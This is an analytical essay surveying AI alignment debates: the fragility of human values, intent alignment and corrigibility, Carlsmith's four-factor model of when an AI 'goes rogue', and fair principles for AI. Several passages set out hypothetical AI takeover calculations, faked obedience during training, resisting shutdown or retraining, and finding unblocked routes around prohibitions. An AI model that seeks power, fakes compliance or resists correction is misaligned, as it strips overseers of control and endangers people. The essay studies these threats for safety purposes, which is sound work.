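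Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think that somebody has to list every human preference with its correct weight. They call that a doomed endeavour. An AI could instead aim at whatever people are trying to do, or at something like their extrapolated wishes, but it would need the right idea of "people" and of "trying". They consider this possible in principle but hopeless with present methods. They think it matters much more that the AI lets people modify it when they find a mistake.

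### How little Yudkowsky asks for

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one vital task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Critics sometimes accuse him of demanding perfection, but he anticipated this in the same piece, writing that he is not talking about "total alignment of superintelligences on exact human values", or about certainty that an AI won't kill everyone.

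This is a very low bar, and an outcome could easily clear it without most people judging it good. Yudkowsky and his critics therefore disagree about whether imperfect means can reach a modest outcome, not about whether such an outcome would be welcome.

Yudkowsky does require the AI to be very capable. A sponge is safe, he points out, but it won't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He wants an AGI that can perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a lethal one. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he doesn't recommend it. Such an AI would be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone, and people would have to get it right on the first serious attempt. Yudkowsky doesn't think the problem is impossible. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence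 in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

In another passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts two AI designs, only one of which needs near-perfect values. A sovereign AI shapes the future without accepting human correction, so it has to want "exactly what we extrapolated-want". A corrigible AI accepts correction, retraining and shutdown even though its values differ from ours. Yudkowsky expects attempts to build either one to fail.

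### Whether a slightly misaligned AI would take over

In 2024 Carlsmith separated three questions that discussions of fragility tend to run together:

- How good would the world be after an AI took over?
- Would an AI take over if it could do so very easily and in many different ways?
- Would an AI try to take over if it might well fail?

*Value is Fragile* is about how good the world would be if an AI with the wrong values took over. Carlsmith thinks it is quite reasonable to fear that little of value would follow.

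The fragility of human values hardly affects whether an AI would take over if it easily could. An AI might get 99 percent of what it wants from a world that humans run, and still take over for the last 1 percent if doing so had no downside. Even an AI with perfect goals for the world might take over to achieve them. Its rule would be benevolent, but people would still have lost control. To prevent this, the AI would also have to object to seizing power, even to carry out good plans.

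If the attempt might fail, the AI has to compare the gamble with leaving humans in charge, and here fragility matters from the AI's side. Say it gives a value of 1 to the world after a successful takeover, 0 to a failed attempt, and $h$ to a world that humans run. If it cares only about results, it will try whenever its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p>h$$

Suppose humans go on to optimise the world strongly for their own values. If value is fragile, the AI may find that world as worthless as we would find a world of paperclips. With $h=0.02$, it would gamble on a 3 percent chance. With $h=0.9$, it would need a chance of more than 90 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

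People could make the AI less dangerous without changing its values by raising $h$. Carlsmith suggests that humans could credibly commit to sharing some power with AIs, or to treating them decently. This would work best with an AI whose wishes take few resources to satisfy. For example, if it wants at least one paperclip, people can give it one.

### Fragility between people

The Goodhart argument applies to any difference between two sets of values, however small, so Carlsmith points out that it should apply to humans as well. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences inside a simulation. By the standards of *Value is Fragile*, those friends would destroy almost everything worth having. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering.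 They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

People might come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Or people might soon satisfy their selfish wishes and then act on their more generous ones, but designers could try to give AIs wishes that are just as easy to satisfy. Carlsmith himself thinks a great many humans would do much better with the universe, by one another's standards, than a paperclip maximiser would. He thinks we may learn something about AIs from the reasons for this.

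Taken strictly, fragility also undermines perfect alignment. People disagree, so a value function that blends everyone's values will differ at least slightly from each person's own. If every slight difference were ruinous, an AI that matched the blend exactly would create a future worthless to everybody. One way to avoid this is to give each person's own values a share of the resources instead of blending them. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related distinction between an AI with a partial version of human values, which may give people nothing they want, and an AI with the full version at a low weight, which would eventually give them something.

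### How much small differences matter

Katja Grace, who studies the future effects of AI, doubts that small errors would be so destructive. Somebody writing down a list of values might leave out consciousness, just as somebody describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. But a machine that learns from photographs includes nostrils in the faces it produces, which may be slightly off but are still very much like faces. She expects an AI that learns values from data to make similarly mild errors, which could result in a wonderful utopia, though not the best one.

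She also thinks the usual argument assumes an AI that takes over quickly and keeps its values forever. If people can keep modifying AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than those systems gain influence.

Wentworth replied that "small" means nothing until somebody says how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Ideas that seem close together to a person may be far apart in an AI's model of the world. Image recognition offers some evidence for this worry. When researchers simply search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, they tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. Grace's faces are ordinary samples from what a network has learned, but a superintelligence that pursued its learned values to the limit would be doing something more like this search.

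Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, expected networks to learn more human concepts from richer data. He also noted that an AI would keep learning as it grew more capable. Wentworth accepted that this might work for trees, but not for values, and he wanted some way to check. He said an engineer building the world's largest bridge would not trust a design just because smaller bridges had stayed up. Much of this disagreement is only apparent, because Shah was predicting what will probably happen, while Wentworth was asking what would justify relying on it.

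Deception is a harder problem for Grace. If an AI behaves well only to get through training, then training is no longer moving its real goals closer to human ones. Those goals could be very far from human values, and arguments about small errors would not apply.

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks both sides were debating an incomplete question. He treats fragility as how much the outcome changes, by human standards, when the motives of those shaping it change. This depends on which motives change and on what happens next. A flawed value function might be disastrous in an AI that maximises it but harmless in one that pursues it mildly. Turner still accepts the central idea of the 2009 essay, that something has to steer the future towards what humans value, but he thinks humans could do this themselves through AIs that accept correction.

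In a discussion with Turner, Wentworth sketched a simple model of this sensitivity. Let $d_i$ be the distance in direction $i$ between the state of the world the AI likes best and the state that is really best. For small distances, the value lost is about

$$\tfrac12\sum_i \lambda_i d_i^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ is large if people care a lot about changes in that direction. An AI that prefers the wrong colour of building does almost no harm, but one that is equally far out about consciousness may ruin everything. Wentworth warns that the model has a long list of problems. One serious limitation is that the formula holds only near the best state, and a powerful AI with the wrong values could end up very far from it.

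The philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection in his review of the 2025 book, distinguishing imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment. The AIs of 2025 often failed to do what their users wanted, but he saw little evidence in this that later ones would try to disempower humanity. He also argued that even a badly misaligned AI might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its agreements, and that people could use each generation of AIs to help align the next. He still considers the existential risk from AI enormously important, and has put it at somewhere between 1 and 10 percent.

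Bensinger agrees that alignment does not have to be perfect, but he worries that AIs will find new and better options as they become more capable. A general who behaves well with a tiny army may still stage a coup with a large one, even if the ruler adds only one soldier a day. Bensinger also doubts that a dislike of risk would help for long, because humans left in charge might build a rival, which is a risk for the AI too. Once an AI no longer needs anything from people, it has no obvious reason to keep its promises.

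MacAskill is right that an AI can fail constantly without wanting power. But as Bensinger rightly says, it's hard to learn how an AI would use an opportunity it has never had. This difficulty should make everyone less certain, especially Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim to be nearly certain.

### AI that cares about humans very slightly

People need very little to live well compared with what a superintelligence might control. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that took over the solar system and devoted a billionth of the Sun's energy to human welfare could leave Earth all the sunlight it now gets.

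Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, disagreed with Soares because he thinks it quite plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat nice to us, as humans are somewhat nice to animals. Soares considers horses, which still exist although the economy no longer needs them, because some people like having them around. He grants that an AI would spare us if it preferred having humans around to anything it could build from our bodies, but he thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care in that way.

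Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up millions of preferences, one of which is for free people to get what they want. They doubt that this would save us, because the AI's other preferences would distort this one, as with the edited mosquitoes, and the AI could interpret it in many ways. They give several examples, as illustrations rather than predictions. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's spite and vengefulness along with their love, or hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

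The examples show that a little care may not be enough. They don't show that the bad versions are likely, because the number of possible interpretations is little evidence of which one an AI would learn. An AI trained on human writing has seen a vast number of examples of what people mean by getting what they want. Most of the futures in these examples also have survivors, so they would meet the standard in *AGI Ruin* even if the survivors hated them. A sliver of kindness could be enough to refute the claim that everybody dies, but Christiano would need AI to have much more of it, and of the right kind, to get a future that most people judge good.

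### When a near miss is worse

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues that giving an AI nearly human values could be worse than giving it values nothing like ours. A paperclip maximiser would have no particular reason to create minds, but an AI with nearly human values might fill the universe with them, since humans value conscious life. If that AI got one crucial thing wrong, such as how much suffering matters, it could create far more suffering than a paperclip maximiser would.

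The most extreme version is an AI that has the right values with the sign reversed, so it minimizes what it should maximize. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward while training a language model. While they slept, the model learned to produce the kind of text that their human raters had marked as worst.

But this argument requires a very specific mistake, in which the AI keeps the human interest in creating minds but loses the human horror of torturing them, which is among the strongest and most widespread values people have. Grace's doubts about deleting a single value apply here, as does Yudkowsky's view that present techniques are too crude to get an AI so close to human values. An AI with alien goals might also cause a lot of suffering, for example by running experiments on conscious minds or fighting other AIs,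 so missing human values by a wide margin is not clearly safe. The comparison also depends on ethics. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may well prefer a universe of paperclips to a flawed human one, but someone who also values happiness could accept a fair amount of suffering before agreeing.

Tomasik's argument gives designers a reason to guard against specific errors, such as a reversed sign, and to check for them before an AI has much power. It is a much weaker reason to want AI values to be less human, because nobody has a good estimate of how likely terrible near misses are compared with harmless ones.

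## The case for AI that follows instructions safely

The argument from fragility concerns an AI that shapes the whole future according to its own values. People who hire an accountant want only someone who does the accounts, doesn't steal and leaves if dismissed. They can get this from an accountant whose politics, religion and taste in music they dislike. Some alignment researchers think developers should want something similar from a powerful AI.

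### Trying to do what the operator wants

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". This standard, intent alignment, concerns the AI's motives and not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that the operator would mind.

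In one of Christiano's examples, an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, though it is wrong about what that is. Learning that the operator prefers oranges would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned. The AI also has to judge when to ask, by weighing how much the fruit matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, and it may judge that badly too.

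This definition of alignment permits some serious errors. For example, an aligned AI might try to build an aligned successor and accidentally build a dangerous one. Rohin Shah defends the definition anyway, because he thinks it isolates the urgent part of the problem. He thinks an AI that tries to help and makes mistakes is much less likely to cause human extinction than one that is trying to do something else.

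Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. "Trying" can't simply mean pursuing whatever the training process selected for. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet few people are trying to have as many descendants as possible. He finds "what H wants" even harder to define, as the example of Maya's cake shows. But the AI now needs only a rough idea of what Maya wants from the task, and she can send back a cake she didn't want.

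Intent alignment doesn't by itself restrict the AI's methods. An AI that cared only about finding out what its operator really wants might scan the operator's brain. It might also conclude that seizing power is the best way to serve the operator. A safe AI therefore also has to accept some limits, including obeying an order to shut down.

### An AI that need not be fit to rule

Carlsmith includes such limits in his definition of solving the alignment problem, since its two goals are safety and access to the benefits of superintelligence. He distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it and from handling it. People avoid the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents and keep control of them but miss most of the benefits.

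He deliberately does not list an AI that people would happily put in charge of the universe among the benefits. He suspects that such an AI is much harder to build than one that follows instructions safely, and he is not convinced that rule by a perfectly benevolent AI would be ideal. His standard is well above the very low bar in *AGI Ruin*, but he does not ask for methods that would work on AIs of unlimited power, since people could ask the superintelligent AIs they already trust for help with the next ones.

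Yudkowsky calls an AI fit to rule a sovereign AI. Carlsmith wants something closer to Yudkowsky's corrigible AI, which accepts correction, though Carlsmith finds the word "corrigible" ambiguous. Yudkowsky sometimes uses it for any powerful AI that is safe without having exactly the right values. Other writers use it for an AI that lets people shut it down or change its values. These are different properties, since humans fight hard against death and brainwashing but are not trying to kill everybody else.

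### Why prohibitions tolerate more error than goals

Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in late 2025, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, as a reply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He grants for the sake of argument that value is fragile and that AIs will have strange motives. But he thinks safety depends mostly on the motives that make an AI refuse to do certain things, and less on what it wants for the distant future.

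An AI might care about lying in two ways. It might try to bring about a world with few lies, in which case it could tell one lie now to prevent five later. Or it might have a prohibition against lying and reject any action that involves it, even if this will lead it to tell five lies next week.

Carlsmith wants instruction-following to work like a prohibition, with the AI checking whether each action follows its current instructions. An AI that instead tried to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't follow any more instructions once it was shut down.

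People will also want AIs to pursue long-term results, such as building up a business over ten years. The AI doesn't have to care about those results for their own sake. Just as a virtuous person might work tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it, an obedient AI might work tirelessly on the business because it was instructed to, and its goal will change if the instructions do.

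Carlsmith thinks prohibitions can tolerate more error because an AI uses them to sort its options and does not try to maximise them. He compares asking an image model to pick out the cats in a set of photographs, including some quite unlike those it trained on, with asking it to produce the most catlike image possible. A model with a slightly odd idea of a cat may still sort the photographs well. But to make the most catlike image, it has to search for whatever scores highest by that idea, and the result may depend heavily on the idea's oddities.

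People can alter a picture of a gorilla so that an image classifier labels it a school bus, though any human would still see a gorilla. Yet classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses, even on pictures they weren't trained on. Carlsmith thinks an AI with alien motives might similarly be reliable enough at recognising which actions its instructions allow.

Suppose one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Carlsmith argues that the second AI may be just as safe, provided honesty and schmonesty agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would probably also disagree about some bizarre hypotheticals. If you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, that disagreement makes you a little less confident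 in Bob, but gives you no strong reason to expect him to lie.

An honest person makes sure that what they do is honest enough, then thinks about other things, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Even an AI that did look for the action that best fit "schmonesty", a slightly wrong version of honesty, might well do something peculiar without trying to take over. A wish to act schmonestly today usually gives an AI no reason to want power, unlike almost any ambitious goal for the distant future.

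An AI with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations. This leads to catastrophe only if the AI could do enormous harm in one of those situations and its odd behavior there is to seek power. Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say too little about either condition. He has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no similar argument that corrigibility is. Such an argument would have to show that slightly changing a corrigible AI's motives would probably make it try to take over, even if the change made no difference to its behavior in training. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't establish that corrigibility is robust, and Carlsmith presents his own view as a guess.

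The comparison with image models is weakest for an AI that is trying very hard to achieve something. Ordinary photographs aren't chosen to fool a classifier, but an AI with an ambitious task searches through many plans, and the most effective ones may include some that its prohibitions wrongly allow. Carlsmith suggests that if the AI pursues the task only because it follows instructions, a fault in its instruction-following might also weaken the pursuit, making the AI less useful instead of dangerous. He accepts that this reply doesn't work if the prohibition has to restrain a goal that the AI holds independently of its instructions.

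### Four factors that decide whether an AI goes rogue

By "going rogue" Carlsmith means such things as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He thinks an AI's choice depends on four features of its motives:

- **Satisfaction** is how happy the AI is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- **Inhibition** is how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to succeed.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt.
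- **Ambition** is how much it wants the power it would gain.

The choice also depends on which options people leave open to the AI. A crude formula, which is not Carlsmith's own, shows how all this fits together. Let $s$, $i$, $f$ and $a$ stand for the four factors in the order of the list, and let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The AI goes rogue if

$$p\,a-(1-p)\,f-i>s$$

Suppose an AI does the paperwork for a shipping company, but training has left it wanting most of all to turn the galaxy into sorted lists, an outcome people would consider worthless. Its ambition is 100, its satisfaction 30, its failure aversion 50 and its inhibition 60, and it has an 80 percent chance of success if it goes rogue. Going rogue is worth 80 − 10 − 60 = 10 to this AI and its job is worth 30, so it carries on with the paperwork. Its inhibition doesn't need to be exactly right either, since it could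 fall by almost a third, to just above 40, without changing the decision.

Now suppose the AI thinks of a way to seize power that involves hardly anything it objects to, so its inhibition is only 20. With everything else unchanged, going rogue is now worth 50, and the AI tries to seize power. More ambition could have the same effect. If an operator ordered the original AI to make the company dominant for a thousand years, and this doubled its ambition, going rogue would be worth 90.

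People can make up for weak inhibition by making a takeover harder. If the chance of success falls to 30 percent, even the AI with an inhibition of 20 values the attempt at −25 and doesn't try. But if the chance rises to 99 percent, the original AI values it at 38.5 and goes ahead despite its stronger inhibition. Yudkowsky and Soares have something like the 99 percent case in mind. Carlsmith hopes people can still restrict the options of less capable AIs, and that those AIs could help align their successors.

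Designers could also try to limit an AI's ambition. Companies want AIs that pursue results over several years, but Carlsmith sees no clear commercial demand for AIs that care about every galaxy for the rest of time. An AI that watches other AIs for suspicious behaviour, or helps with alignment research, may not need long-term goals.

### Harmful routes that the prohibitions miss

Some AIs will need long-term goals, however, and Carlsmith accepts that those goals will give them reasons to get around the prohibitions. The objection he takes most seriously is the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. If designers forbid an AI to lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. If they also forbid it to copy itself to other computers or resist shutdown, it may find a plan that avoids all three. The designers have to anticipate every harmful plan, and a superintelligence may think of some that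 they missed.

Making an AI's values more human would not remove this difficulty. If there are many easy ways to gain power, even an AI with a saint's principles might find one that those principles allow.

Carlsmith has several partial answers. He thinks designers may be able to identify and forbid many of the most important kinds of rogue behaviour. They might also tell the AI to behave "corrigibly" and rely on its understanding of the word, as people rely on one another to follow the spirit of a rule. They could use other AIs to look for gaps in the instructions. These measures seem most promising if the AI has only a few routes to power, so they depend on keeping its options limited.

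The prohibitions also need the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will override them when enough is at stake. An AI that gives infinite weight to never lying may spend all its time reducing the last tiny chance that something it writes is false. If it has two absolute prohibitions, it may find that every option violates one of them. Carlsmith therefore prefers finite weights, which still have to be roughly right.

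An AI that never lies might build another AI to lie for it. It might also learn to understand the world so differently that its old idea of lying no longer applies, as if someone had defined lying in terms of Newton's physics and then learned quantum mechanics. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith adds that AIs will face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so he wants AIs to do philosophy as humans do.

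All of this assumes that the AI is not pretending to be obedient. Carlsmith's plan is to get an AI to follow instructions where it has no chance of successfully going rogue, make sure it is not faking, and study how its behaviour carries over to new situations. Only then would people put it in situations where it could go rogue, and instruct it not to. Alien motives make the plan harder because they make the AI's behaviour less predictable. He thinks the plan might work, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with strange drives and wants people to find an alternative quickly.

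### Whether anyone can build a corrigible AI

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better aim for now than sovereign AI, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. An AI with nearly any goal has a reason to stop its operators from changing that goal. If its goal is to cure cancer, for example, it will probably cure less cancer if they give it a different one.

Yudkowsky also relies on "coherence arguments". An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the item it started with and less money. He expects powerful AIs to avoid such losses and therefore to act as if they were maximising one consistent value function. But an AI that refuses to tell one lie now, even if that means telling five next week, is not minimising lies or maximising anything else obvious.

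Carlsmith replies that such an AI can have perfectly consistent preferences at each moment, even if they change over time, and that the theorems behind these arguments don't involve time. He also doubts that small inconsistencies would harm an AI much. A person who wants to get ahead in life will probably gain more from going to the gym or learning to speak in public than from becoming immune to bets that exploit their inconsistencies.

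Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that corrigibility is hard to reconcile with an AI having other goals. But Herd thinks the conflict disappears if following instructions or accepting correction is the AI's main goal, and everything else is a means to it. The researcher Max Harms has developed a version of this idea. Herd admits that no human is like this, but he sees nothing incoherent in wholeheartedly wanting to do what someone else wants.

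A critical reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that ordinary training would produce such a mind. If developers reward an AI for completing tasks, the part of it that makes plans may learn to treat an order to stop as one more obstacle. That part would then work against the AI's prohibitions. This objection is stronger than the one from coherence because it concerns how developers are likely to train AIs rather than what a rational mind must be like. Developers could respond by rewarding obedience as well as results, though nobody knows whether that would be enough.

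Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about situations unlike an AI's training applies here too. Carlsmith thinks developers might reduce the difference between training and real work. They could make an AI more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of that work, so that the AI could not tell which tasks they were checking.

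Making an AI corrigible takes time. In December 2025 a questioner asked Carlsmith to imagine a company that has just invented a new kind of AI. A rival country has stolen the previous one, and the company has two months before it puts a million copies of the new AI in charge of its research. Carlsmith agreed that a fundamentally new kind of AI would be a good reason to fear that the old safety methods had stopped working. Developers who could make an AI corrigible in five careful years might fail if they had only two months.

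### A rough understanding may be enough

Herd argues that an approximate understanding is good enough for an AI that does what a particular person or small group wants at the moment, but not for an independent AI that has to match human values.

Suppose a mayor tells an AI to make the city's roads safer, and it plans to close half of them because it wrongly assumes she doesn't mind how people get to work. An AI that follows instructions can describe the plan first, and the mayor will tell it to change the plan. A sovereign AI with the same misunderstanding would close the roads, and nobody could make it reopen them.

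Herd suggests giving the AI a standing instruction to check that it has understood people before it acts. Operators could also tell it to explain its goals, or to shut down so that they can adjust it. The AI could be wrong about other things, such as traffic, but it would still need to understand the instructions to check, explain and shut down, and to follow them when it matters most.

Herd also expects developers to choose this target whether or not it is the best one. Nearly everyone prefers their own values to an average of humanity's, so people in charge of an AI project will tend to prefer an AI that takes their orders.

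### Whose instructions the AI follows

Obedience is also the main weakness of this target. An AI that will do almost anything its operator wants, like the AGI that served would-be dictators, is good for the world only if the operator wants good things.

Giving many people their own obedient AIs might keep any one person from becoming a dictator, but Herd considers this arrangement highly dangerous too. If people can use AI to become more powerful and can hide what they are doing, he expects the most vicious to win. He thinks disaster isn't certain but that preventing it would require drastic safeguards.

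Carlsmith is interested in AIs that behave like conscientious objectors. Such an AI would refuse to take part in an atrocity, but it would not resist if its operators then tried to retrain it or shut it down. Its refusals could prevent much misuse by ordinary customers, who can't retrain the AI. They would help much less against a tyrant who controls the training, because the tyrant could train it to stop refusing. An AI that resisted retraining would be harder to abuse, but also harder to correct if its values were wrong.

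Operators with good intentions may also go wrong. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, worried that an AI could damage people's values while sincerely trying to help. It might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement couldn't keep up. It might offer them things as hard to resist as an addictive game, or convince them with moral arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

Shah thought a well-motivated AI would realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they do. Dai replied that the AI can't tell which actions are drastic unless it already knows a good deal about what people value. Christiano regards problems of this kind as separate from alignment. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but the problems are no less important to anyone who wants a future that most people will judge good.

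### Dangerous power in obedient machines

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether humans or machines hold that power. He worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether one exists, but an ASI might quickly discover something that humans would have taken centuries to find or never found.

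Some people would use artificial superintelligence (ASI) to try to kill large numbers of people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attracted more than 10,000 recruits, and in the 1990s its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that ASI would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

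An aligned ASI might refuse to help them, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. People don't agree about which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and armies, open-source developers and rival companies will set different limits. Removing the limits may also be cheap. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

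Nielsen also thinks alignment work can increase the danger. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This training made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race to build ASI. Nielsen compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but won't win an Olympic medal by itself. He would rather people worked on governance and on defences outside the AI companies.

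Carlsmith gives a good objection to his own pessimism. Somebody in 5000 BCE, told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, would probably have predicted disaster without foreseeing democracy or the rule of law. Obedient AIs might help people improve their institutions again and build defences, though attacking may turn out to be much easier than defending. Carlsmith would ask corrigible superintelligences for help with this problem, and he accepts that the answer might include enforced limits on AI development.

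Nielsen gives a strong reason not to rely on obedience alone, but a weaker reason to stop working on it. An ASI that ignores its operators could be at least as dangerous as one that obeys them, and it would not help with defence. He is right that better instruction-following makes AI more attractive to customers and so speeds up its development. But that also means companies will pay for much of this work even if people worried about catastrophe don't take part. Companies have far less reason to pay for institutions that limit what they or their customers may tell an AI to do.

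## The case for fair principles and a minimum standard

An obedient AI needs some limits on what its operators may ask for, and people with different religions and moralities won't agree on what those limits should be. Iason Gabriel thinks the aim should be to find rules that people with different values can all accept, perhaps for different reasons, rather than the limits that fit everybody's values most closely.

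Gabriel's argument doesn't depend on how hard it is to discover people's values or combine them. He takes much of it from the political philosopher John Rawls, who observed that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Gabriel doubts that evidence and reason alone would persuade everyone of the true morality, even if philosophers found it. An AI that acted on that morality would impose it on people who didn't believe in it, and if the AI were powerful, this could become a form of domination. Acting on an exact blend of everyone's values would raise a similar problem, because hardly anyone holds that blend.

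### Three ways to choose principles

Suppose a comedian asks an AI for a sketch that mocks the founder of a major religion. Many believers consider this a grave wrong, and some countries punish it as blasphemy. Others prize the freedom to mock religion. Gabriel describes three procedures for choosing principles for AI. This case shows how they differ, although he doesn't apply them to it.

One procedure is to search people's existing moral beliefs for a global overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people around the world already support for their own reasons. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, which have justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Nearly everyone agrees that people deserve protection from violence, so the AI must not help anyone track down and attack the comedian. But that agreement doesn't settle whether the AI should write the sketch.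 Gabriel admits that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while more ambitious rights give more guidance but have less support.

The consensus may also be weaker than it looks. Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but wide differences in how people interpreted these principles. The comedian and an offended believer could both promise to avoid harm and still disagree about whether the sketch is harmful. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America.

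Another procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance. The people choosing a rule don't know their own beliefs or their place in society, so each might turn out to be a comedian, a devout believer or a member of a small religion that the majority enjoys ridiculing. They judge which rule they could live with in any of these positions. They might let the AI write the sketch for an adult who asks, but forbid it to write material meant to intimidate a minority. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* points out that the public can examine a general principle more easily than a huge dataset of individual choices. But someone who believes that God forbids blasphemy may see no reason to put that belief aside and may feel that using the veil settles the matter against them in advance.

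Gabriel's remaining option, social choice, takes people's actual opinions and combines them by a vote or some other rule. Suppose 100 people rank three policies for the sketch (the numbers are invented):

- 45 people put refusing first, then writing it with a warning, then writing it freely.
- 40 people put writing it freely first, then the warning, then refusing.
- 15 people put the warning first, then writing it freely, then refusing.

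If everyone votes for their favourite policy, refusing wins with 45 votes. But refusing would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other policies by 55 to 45, and the sketch with a warning would beat both of its rivals. The same opinions therefore lead to a refusal under one voting rule and a sketch with a warning under another. Arrow's theorem means that no voting rule avoids every such problem. The outcome also depends on whether the whole world votes together or each country votes separately.

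Voting has one advantage over the veil, which is that it can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, not just that they would in an imaginary situation. Gabriel thinks the procedures could be combined, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion, since past majorities have accepted serious injustices.

### Justifying an AI to the people it affects

Gabriel later developed this view with Geoff Keeling in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), which criticises two popular targets: following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel and Keeling think both are incomplete, because an AI that deals with several parties in many settings needs more guidance. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither gives due weight to the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects.

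For example, a landlord might use an AI to decide which flats to repair first. The AI could help the landlord, never lie to the tenants and injure nobody, yet always leave the same family until last. That family has a claim to fair treatment even though they don't use the AI. Gabriel and Keeling would align the AI with principles that come from a fair process for dealing with such claims.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by criticising the use of preferences to align AI. People construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, so their preferences change with context, and some values can't be measured on a common scale. When many people's preferences are added up, people may also gain by misreporting what they want. Adding them up also mixes what people want overall with what they think a particular role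 requires.

If an AI marks exams, most pupils would like it to give them a higher mark, but nearly all of them might agree that an examiner should hold everyone to the same standard. Satisfying their combined wishes would mean inflating the marks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the AI to follow the standards of a good examiner instead, as negotiated by everyone with a stake in the marking. They also want many AIs with different norms rather than one powerful AI that matches the preferences of humanity. A comedy-writing AI might write a blasphemous sketch that an AI tutor in a primary school would not.

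It matters whether these negotiations really take place. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished justifying a rule by solitary reasoning from justifying it in argument with the people it affects. Levine and colleagues have proposed a halfway option in which an AI anticipates those people's objections, but current language models simulate such debates poorly. Even a good simulation would not give a company the agreement of believers or comedians, because the company would be imagining their objections and answering them itself.

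### Living together without agreeing

Some researchers expect less agreement than this. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would all arrive at the same ethics under ideal conditions. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They would treat moral disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together anyway.

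Leibo and colleagues use Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as their main example of the opposite approach. This is a little unfair, because his AI was supposed to look for agreement without assuming that it would find any. But he did give people's idealised wishes authority over their actual ones, and Leibo and colleagues object to that too.

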